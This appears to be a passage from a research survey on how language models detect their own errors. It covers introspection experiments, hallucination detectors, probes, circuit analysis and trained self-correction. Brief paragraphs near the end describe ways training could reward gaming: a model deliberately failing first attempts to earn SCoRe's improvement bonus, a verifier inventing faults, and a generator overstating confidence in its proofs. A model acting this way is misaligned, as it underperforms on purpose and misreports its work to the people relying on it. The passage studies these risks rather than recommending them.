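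Lindsey proposes that the model compares the inserted word with its earlier predictions of what it would output. It could do this through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention would compare the inserted word with the predictions at earlier positions, and a poor match would mark the word as unintended.

This resembles a comparison with a forward model's prediction, except that a forward model predicts the result of a separate command, while a language model's prediction of the next token is itself the command, because the sampling procedure picks a token from it. The comparison can therefore reveal that someone inserted a word or that sampling picked an unlikely one, but not that the prediction was wrong. Lindsey also asked the model directly about the word, whereas the model in Tsui's experiment had to notice the planted sum without being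 asked about it.

### Unusual text or a departure from an intention?

A model could disown "bread" simply because it is a strange response to a sentence about a painting, without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey's injection counts against this explanation, because it changed the model's answer without changing any of the text. But the injection may have made "bread" seem a natural response by changing how the model understood the sentence. This is possible even if the model can copy out the sentence correctly.

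G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this more directly with Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights are public. They asked it to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they had inserted "Haggis is", the model usually reported it. They then replaced the intermediate results the model had stored while reading the question with those it stores when asked to describe haggis. The model now reported the inserted words as its own, even though the replacement could be made after the answer was complete, without changing its text. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse replacement made the model report an insertion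 when it had written the whole answer itself. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though the right moment to make the replacement varied.

The researchers had also found numbers inside the model that track how surprising each new token is. If the model were only detecting unusual text, the replacement should have worked through these numbers. They split the replacement's effect into the part that involved the model's representations of surprise and uncertainty and the part that didn't. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the second reproduced the whole effect.

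This is strong evidence against a simple surprise signal, but it doesn't prove that the model checked the answer against an earlier intention. The researchers replaced everything the model had stored at the question, including its representation of the question itself. If the replacement came from a request to describe haggis, the model could accept an answer about haggis and reject one about pizza just by checking whether the answer fit the question. A better test would swap stored results between two runs of the *same* question in which the model had settled on different foods.

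Models also use more superficial cues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences, for instance for blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and none of its own text. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model flagged an insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. In another test, software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

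### Detecting the injection itself

Most of the dispute over Lindsey's study concerns a different experiment, in which he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The text contained nothing out of place, so the model had to rely on its internal state. But it might have detected only that something was abnormal.

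Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials that changed only the prompt, with statements such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, which could detect injections, often reported an injection on these trials too. When given the option of reporting a change to the text instead, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. They seem to have detected an abnormality but not its source.

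Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a limit to this explanation. They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with an irrelevant word such as "Bread", and injected nothing. If any odd text could trigger a report, this should have caused false alarms, but neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B produced any. However, one odd word may be a weaker disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

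In tests with 821 injected concepts, Qwen reported an injected thought on up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept on at most 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Some of the reports also reflect a tendency to say yes. On 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen with an injected concept claimed to feel as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

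The effect also depends heavily on the setup. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with two concepts injected at layer 84. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the same model detected 32% of injections at layer 30 but only 4% at layer 70, so the choice of layer may explain the failure.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can use stored results from earlier in a conversation. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The text was the same with and without the injection. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability that the model would answer "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the explanation, it rose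 only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But the model did about as well when the prompt wrongly told it that the researchers had changed its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B detects injected thoughts. By default, components the paper calls gates push the model to answer "no". An injection activates many other components, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, which together suppress the gates. Restoring the gates to their undisturbed state reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The ability comes from post-training. Before it, the model reported a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

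A general alarm of this kind fits most of the evidence about injected thoughts, but it doesn't explain the inserted-word experiment well. There, injecting the matching concept made the model less likely to report a problem, whereas a general alarm should have made it more likely. The abilities to detect injected thoughts and inserted words also peaked at different layers of Opus 4.1, which suggests that they use different mechanisms. The model most likely detects an inserted word by comparing it with something it stored earlier, though what it stored may be its understanding of the question rather than an intention to say a particular word.

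### When the intention is wrong

If the model compares words with its intentions, the comparison still doesn't show whether a word is right. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", but Llama flagged it because Llama would have chosen something else. Lindsey's injection didn't make "bread" a better response to the sentence, but Opus 4.1 accepted the word more often afterwards.

Comparing an output with a prediction of it can catch slips that arise after the intention forms, such as a wrong motor program or an unlucky choice of token, but not a mistake in the intention itself. The monitor in Norman's model of action has the same limit. If a model had learned a false date and someone inserted the true one in its reply, the comparison would even flag the true date as an error.

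## Signs of error inside a language model

Even when the answer a model intends to give is wrong, the computation behind it may differ from the computation behind a right answer, for instance because several answers were nearly tied. Researchers have looked for such differences mostly to catch *hallucinations*, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes make. They have used token probabilities, disagreement among repeated answers, and patterns in the model's internal numbers.

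### Competing tokens

The cheapest signal is a by-product of writing: the probabilities *p* that the model gives to the possible next tokens. Their *entropy* measures how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model is stating the year a bridge opened and has written "19". If it gives "12" a probability of 0.5, "13" 0.4 and "14" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If it gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11.

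This resembles conflict between responses in people. Some detectors use Nozari's measure, the gap between the two strongest candidates. Like that measure, they miss errors that the model has learned, because a model that has learned the wrong year will give that year a high probability. In people, the right response can still become stronger than the wrong one after a hasty keypress, but a language model's probabilities for a token don't change after the token is sampled. Any further evidence has to come from the computation at later tokens.

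To score a whole answer, researchers usually average −ln *p* over the tokens the model wrote. (*Perplexity* is *e* raised to that average.) The average can hide doubt about the one token that matters. If the model gives the year in a 20-token answer a probability of 0.5 and every other token 0.99, the average is 0.044. That is lower than the 0.051 of an answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.95, so the answer with the doubtful year looks more certain. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this kind, in which the model got only the year wrong in the date December 15, 2022.

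Token probabilities also reflect wording. A model may assign similar probabilities to "It opened in" and "The bridge opened in" while giving the same year either way.

### Disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, ignores differences in wording. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, sampling tokens at random, and groups the answers by meaning. The entropy formula is the same, but each *p* is the share of answers in one group. If seven of ten answers give 1912 in various wordings, two give 1913 and one gives 1914, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It is zero if all ten give 1912, and 2.30 if they give ten different years.

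The method can work well. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88 for four small models answering trivia questions. But Pawar and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4 across seven tests, with four close to chance. A score based on how much the average token probability varied between samples did better on every test for the same model, at 0.56 to 0.81.

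Semantic entropy did poorly partly because the samples tended to agree. Depending on the test, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, which makes the entropy zero. Some of this agreement probably came from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by text similarity, and two readings of the amount on a handwritten cheque can look nearly identical even if one digit differs. On the cheques, standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50, but a version that used the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.77, so the samples can't all have been the same.

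Disagreement between a model's answers can also cause false alarms. When asked how many people sit on the jury in a criminal trial, a model may answer 6 or 12, and each is correct in some jurisdictions.

Real agreement on a wrong answer is a more serious problem. Sampling again changes only the random choice of tokens, and the weights and the question stay the same. If a model gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, ten samples will almost never all repeat it. If it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, all ten will agree on it in about 90% of cases. Repeated sampling can therefore expose a slip or a guess, but it will usually miss an error the model makes consistently.

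*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors and other errors. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

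The AUROC for detecting these errors with semantic entropy can fall below 0.5, the chance level, because the errors have almost no semantic entropy while some correct answers have a little. Suppose all the errors have zero entropy and 20% of correct answers have more than zero. If we compare a random correct answer with a random error, the correct answer looks less certain 20% of the time and the two tie the other 80%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.40.

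Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

Token probabilities can help detect some errors even when all of a model's sampled answers fall into one group. In such cases, Pawar and colleagues found that token-level uncertainty was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven tests. Still, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers had lower uncertainty than the median right answer.

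### Reading hidden activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. To train one, researchers collect many answers, mark each as right or wrong, and record the list of numbers **h** in the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. They then look for weights **w** and a constant *b* that make

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

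as accurate as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.

A probe can catch some confident errors because the marked answers it is trained on give it outside information that entropy lacks. Phillips and colleagues found many trivia questions on which Qwen3-4B's semantic entropy was near zero, whether its answer was right or wrong. A probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. On Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, probes trained and tested on the same set of questions reached 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors.

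*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table gives some of the detectors' AUROCs for Qwen3-14B. Two of these detectors question the model directly. One asks it to state its confidence as a number, and the other asks whether its answer is true and measures the probabilities of the two possible replies.

| Signal | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Code |
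|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy (five samples) | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| A probe (SAPLMA) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

No single signal works best in every case. Stated confidence was generally weak, with scores of 0.50 to 0.69 across four models and all types of task. The model's probabilities for "true" and "false" are more informative than the confidence it states. None of the more than 500 scores in the full comparison is below 0.5, although a useless detector should score below 0.5 about half the time. The researchers may have reversed the scores that did, which would make the lowest reported scores too high.

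### What a probe has learned

A high AUROC on one dataset can come from clues that have little to do with error. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined a popular collection of answers based on supplied documents. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, but in only about half on the other tasks. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and no others scored 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70. A simple probe scored 0.80 on this collection, but only 0.51 on a different set of questions.

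Probes transfer better between similar tasks. Tan and colleagues trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, and the probes still had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors. In *CrossHallu* (2026), Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman trained detectors on English questions and tested them on Arabic translations, and vice versa. The signal carried over for most of the six models, though the losses varied. But *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that neither a standard probe nor an improved one transferred reliably among three sets of questions.

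*Grounding Probes* (2026) found that even a probe that still ranks answers well on a new task may need a new threshold. Perplexity and semantic entropy require no training, but they also need a threshold, and their usefulness varies by task and model.

A probe may also detect hard questions instead of errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a probe to read a small model's activations during its first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic problems, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token probabilities. On a further 1,164 questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the activations. The probe still picked up something besides difficulty, because when the model gave one right and one wrong answer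 to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. Much of this information was also in the text, since a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

If a model had private knowledge of its own errors, its activations should predict them better than another model's activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found no such advantage on standard tests, where models tend to get the same questions right. Where the models disagreed, a model's own activations were better predictors on factual questions but not on mathematics. The researchers suggest that the factual advantage comes from how each model retrieves its own memories. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar lack of private knowledge in two larger models trained to predict their own and each other's correctness.

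Lu (2026) points out in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that a probe trained on right and wrong answers may learn to detect the model's opinion of its answer instead of the answer's correctness, because the two usually agree. Lu separated them by comparing wrong answers that a model confidently endorsed with right answers that it confidently rejected. The probes often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. In all four models, the pattern that transferred between mathematics and factual recall followed the model's opinion. Such a probe reproduces the model's false beliefs, even though it is a separate program trained on correct labels.

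### A check that runs too early

Probes show what an outside observer can read from a model. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in four small models to find out what a model itself checks. The models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B, its mathematics version, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini.

Each model was given a short problem, such as how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and gets 8 more, followed by the solution "5 + 8 = 13. So, Jane has 13 apples." It had to complete the sentence "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers introduced errors by changing either the sum or the final answer to another number from 10 to 19. They counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both the faulty solution and the version without the error correctly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B did this for about 60% of pairs, and the other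 models did it for 86% to 99%.

To find the components responsible, the researchers built on a method called activation patching. They store each component's output while the model reads the faulty solution. The model then reads the correct solution while they replace one component's output with the stored one. If the verdict moves from "valid" towards "invalid", that component helps detect the error.

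Testing every connection this way would take too long, so they estimated each connection's effect. They multiplied the difference between its stored and current values by the gradient, which is how steeply the verdict changes with that value. They then added connections, starting with the most influential, until the resulting *circuit* reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's preference between the two verdicts. This took 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

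Many of these connections involved attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Some heads in the lower and middle layers responded to whether the sum matched the final answer. For example, one head in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B attended strongly from a digit of the answer to the same digit of the sum, but only weakly if the digits differed. The researchers call these *consistency heads*. They compare two numbers in the text without working out 5 + 8.

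A solution that repeats its error should therefore pass the check. The researchers tested this with solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. So, Jane has 16 apples."

| Model | Pairs right, error only in the sum | Pairs right, same error in sum and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

Yet all four models gave the right sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves.

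To confirm the role of the consistency heads, the researchers gave six of them in Qwen-2.5-1.5B the attention pattern from a solution whose numbers didn't match. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors. The heads can therefore control the verdict, but because the researchers also multiplied the attention by 3.1, the experiment doesn't show how much the heads normally influence it.

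The models failed to use the correct sum, apparently because they computed it in layers above the ones that check for consistency. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained probes to read the correct sum from each layer, and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, above the consistency heads. Until a language model writes a token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result in layer 22 can't reach a check in layer 12. Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation, since the sum was partly readable in its middle layers and it caught more of the repeated errors than any other model. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B fits less well, because the sum was moderately readable in its middle layers too, but it caught the fewest.

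In the most direct test, the researchers took the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-1.5B in layer 22 at the first digit of the sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model's late layers are predicting what comes next, so they should represent the "3" of 13. The addition supplied this prediction just as the model began to process the wrong "6". The model then detected many more repeated errors, and its performance did not drop markedly on solutions with an error only in the sum.

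The paper reports "an accuracy improvement of around 81%" but doesn't define it. The figure probably means percentage points, which would put the rise in accuracy at 12% to about 93%. A relative gain of 81% would have raised accuracy only to about 22%, which would hardly close the gap as the researchers say it did. The same kind of intervention also greatly improved Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, but improved Llama-3.2-3B only modestly.

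In these models, the parts that check a sum are largely separate from the parts that compute it, but this separation doesn't make the check reliable. The checking parts have no independent evidence about the sum, so they compare one copy of the error with another. Copying the late result helped by giving them more access to the computation.

It is uncertain how far the finding extends. The models were small, the problems were sums of two single-digit numbers, and the researchers had written the errors themselves. The models also had to give a verdict immediately. A model that first writes out "5 + 8 = 13" can then process the sum from its lowest layer up, which removes the timing problem.

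The method is also limited because Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for circuits using only pairs that the models had judged correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a circuit can explain a model's successes but miss the causes of its failures. On one language task, circuits for the small model GPT-2 matched at least 97% of its correct choices but only 11% to 42% of its errors. The explanation for the repeated errors therefore rests mainly on the experiments that changed the models' activations, and less on the circuits.

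### Signals that the model uses

A probe could read the correct sum in layer 22, but the sum had no effect on the verdict until someone moved it. Larger models also fail to use facts they can recall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions that required a Claude model to choose between two scientists. In one setting, for 61% of the questions it got wrong, the model correctly answered two separate questions about the decisive facts.

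A probe's accuracy can't show whether a model uses a signal, so researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kirin tried several ways to improve the small model's answers, including pushing its activations in directions taken from probes, and none worked. The model may still use the signal, since the changes may have been too crude.

There is better evidence that models use confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that altering activations related to confidence changed how often a model declined to answer. About 67% of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence, and a smaller part came from changes in how much confidence it required to answer. Across four models, confidence derived from token probabilities and confidence stated in words each helped predict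 when a model would decline, although stated confidence predicted less well whether the answer was right.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) isolates the part of Gemma 4 31B's activations that correlated with stated confidence but not with token probabilities. Pushing this part towards low confidence made the model decline to answer more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely declined anyway.

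Gemma therefore uses an internal signal to control its behaviour. But if the signal mainly reflects how strongly the model favours an answer, it will help with questions on which the model is uncertain and do little to catch a false date that the model has learned well.

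## Language models reviewing their own answers

After a model answers a question, a user can ask it to reread the answer and fix any errors. The review is a new computation with the whole answer as input, so it can check results that were computed too late for an earlier check, like the sums in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment. But the weights are the same, the answer is still in the conversation, and the model has no new facts about the question. Researchers call revision under these conditions *intrinsic self-correction*, to distinguish it from correction that uses a test result, a search or someone else's comments.

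In 2023, language models asked to review their own answers to reasoning problems usually made those answers worse. Some later models improve their answers, mostly after training that gave them a standard to judge by, or on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

### Early gains and what explained them

Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) has a model write an answer, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments. On one task, writing a text that included a long list of given concepts, the method raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the request for comments explained the task better than the original request. When they put the fuller explanation in the original request, the first answer scored 81.8, and a review lowered the score to 75.1.

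Other early methods relied on an answer key. After each attempt, software compared the model's answer with the key and stopped the process if the answer was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% this way. But the key identified every error and never flagged a right answer, so the model retried only the questions it had gotten wrong. With five options per question, guessing at random among the untried options on those questions would raise accuracy to about 88% after two rounds.

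Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell to 38.1% after one round of review. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after a second.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this conclusion, arguing that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the model always chooses its most probable next token. The prompt's wording does matter. Llama 2 answered 64.0% of the CommonSenseQA questions correctly at first, and 24.0%, 26.0% or 37.5% after one review, depending on how Huang and colleagues worded the request. But they had already met both conditions in some of their tests, where they had Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo choose the most probable token and, in one prompt, told the model that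 its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Accuracy still fell, for example from 91.5% to 88.0% for GPT-4-Turbo on the mathematics problems.

The models seemed to struggle mainly with finding errors. Tyen and colleagues' models could often fix faulty reasoning when given the error's location, but the location has to be right. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that three models did worse when given locations that a model had guessed. This may be because a restart after the error leaves the faulty step in the text, and the new reasoning builds on it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that restarted their reasoning before the error were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as models that restarted after it.

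Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this research in 2024 and argued that researchers had often overstated self-correction by using impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026).

### How a review turns right answers wrong

Suppose a model's first answers have accuracy *a*, and a review fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

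$$(1-a)f - a s$$

The more accurate a model already is, the more a given rate of false alarms lowers its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and changes one in twenty of its right answers to wrong ones loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. It has to fix 45% of its wrong answers to break even.

The table shows five cases. The first two rows come from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from Stav and colleagues. All figures are shares of all questions.

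| Model and task | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The same model with Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, multiple-choice expert questions | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |

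In the first row, Gemini fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right ones to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review is part of the cause. A well-trained model's first answer should already be its best, so an instruction that adds no information about the question can only move the model away from it. In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options also tend to look plausible, so a model that looks for an alternative will find one. Stav and colleagues saw an extreme case in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

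Logical formulas are different because an answer is easy to check. The model has to find true or false values that satisfy every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding them can require a long search, but checking them only requires going down the list. All five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved on this task, and none changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the questions. This is good evidence that the models were actually checking their answers, since a model that simply tried again would have lost some right answers. On a collection of harder reasoning tasks, reviews also tended to help more on the tasks that two other language models had rated easy to verify, with a correlation of 0.65.

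The improvement in the last row of the table may involve no error detection. DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17% of its wrong answers. If each question had five options, a model that switched 63% of its answers to a random other option would correct about 16% of the wrong ones. DeepSeek's first answers were less accurate than random guesses among five options, so changing them at random would have raised its accuracy.

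### Rewarding corrections

Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, first tried to teach self-correction by imitation. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each mathematics problem twice, kept the cases in which the second attempt corrected the first, and trained the model to reproduce them. After this training, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 19.6% of all questions, up from 15.8%, presumably because every training example contained a correction. Adding examples in which both attempts were right fixed this problem, but the model then made few corrections. Another version, trained on artificial pairs of wrong and right answers along with examples in which both attempts were right, never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

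Imitation also taught the models to correct errors that differed from the ones they were currently making. As training went on, the model trained on artificial pairs got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own current answers. On code, a model trained this way repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by a different model, up from 47.3% before training. But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Training therefore has to be *on-policy*, meaning that the model practises on the outputs it currently produces.

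Reinforcement learning does this, because the model writes its own attempts and receives a reward when they are right. Ordinary reinforcement learning still failed. A model can earn the full reward by fixing its first attempt or by getting it right and leaving it alone, and in practice it learned to leave it alone. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement,

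$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where each *r* is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, fixing an answer earns a bonus of 2, spoiling one costs 2, and the bonus is zero if both attempts are right or both are wrong.

With this bonus, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns more in total than two right attempts, so a model could learn to get the first attempt wrong on purpose. There is little sign that this happened. Accuracy on first attempts rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% in a small coding test.

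After SCoRe training, reviews raised accuracy in mathematics from 60.0% to 64.4%. They corrected 5.8% of all answers and changed only 1.4% from right to wrong, so the model had mainly learned when not to change an answer. Final accuracy was 11.8 points higher than that of the original model's first answers, with 7.4 points coming from better first answers and 4.4 from the review. In the coding test, reviews raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

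A review also gives the model more computation, which might help even if the model detects no errors. A fair comparison therefore allows the same number of attempts without review. Kumar and colleagues compared 32 independent answers with 16 answers that the model revised once each, taking the most common final answer from each set. Independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points and revised ones by 10.5, so revision helped more than extra attempts. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for a model that had not been trained to correct itself. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy with nine responses was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a simple vote among nine independent responses.

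### Checking inside the reasoning

Many current models review their work without being asked. In their written reasoning, they often make remarks such as "Wait" and then recheck an earlier step. These models are also more accurate than models that answer immediately, but the checking may not be the reason.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much reflection contributed in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors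 to find. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also found that 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier reasoning.

A perfect monitor would also confirm most of a good model's answers, so the small gain in accuracy is better evidence than the confirmation rate that late checks do little. But Kang and colleagues started counting only when a full answer appeared, so they left out any checks of earlier steps. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined those checks and found that when a model explicitly corrected a step, the step was already right 64% of the time, but the corrections raised that to 84%.

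Kang and colleagues also tested whether training on reflection improves solving or checking. They took long solutions by strong reasoning models and cut the reasoning off after the first, second or a later possible answer, up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the versions with the most reflection gave an accuracy about 4 points higher than training on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Training on other models' checks had made the two models better at solving problems but hardly any better at catching errors. This was again training by imitation, which had also failed to teach Gemini to correct itself.

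### A model that writes and judges proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, shows how much training can change a model's ability to review its own answers. Software can check a numerical answer against a key but can't check a proof this way, and a right answer may follow from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve the proof once it had the verifier's comments.

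The researchers trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored proofs written by a model, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and score it, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians'. But it could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while making up the faults. Experts then graded the verifier's lists of faults, and the researchers trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to do the same and made its grade part of the verifier's reward. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

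Next they trained the generator, which writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Provided the output has the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high only if the generator's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier confirms the faults the generator lists. The generator is therefore rewarded for admitting a fault, but much more for fixing it. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that rated it perfect gets no reward, while one that rated it 0 and described its faults accurately gets 0.24. A generator that writes a perfect proof and rates it perfect gets the full reward of 1.

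However, the reward doesn't encourage caution. If a generator's proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, its expected reward is highest, other things being equal, when it claims a score of 1.

The researchers alternated between the two kinds of training. The generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. In the final experiments, a single network wrote the proofs and judged them. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, judged each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to revise the best ones. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where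 the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

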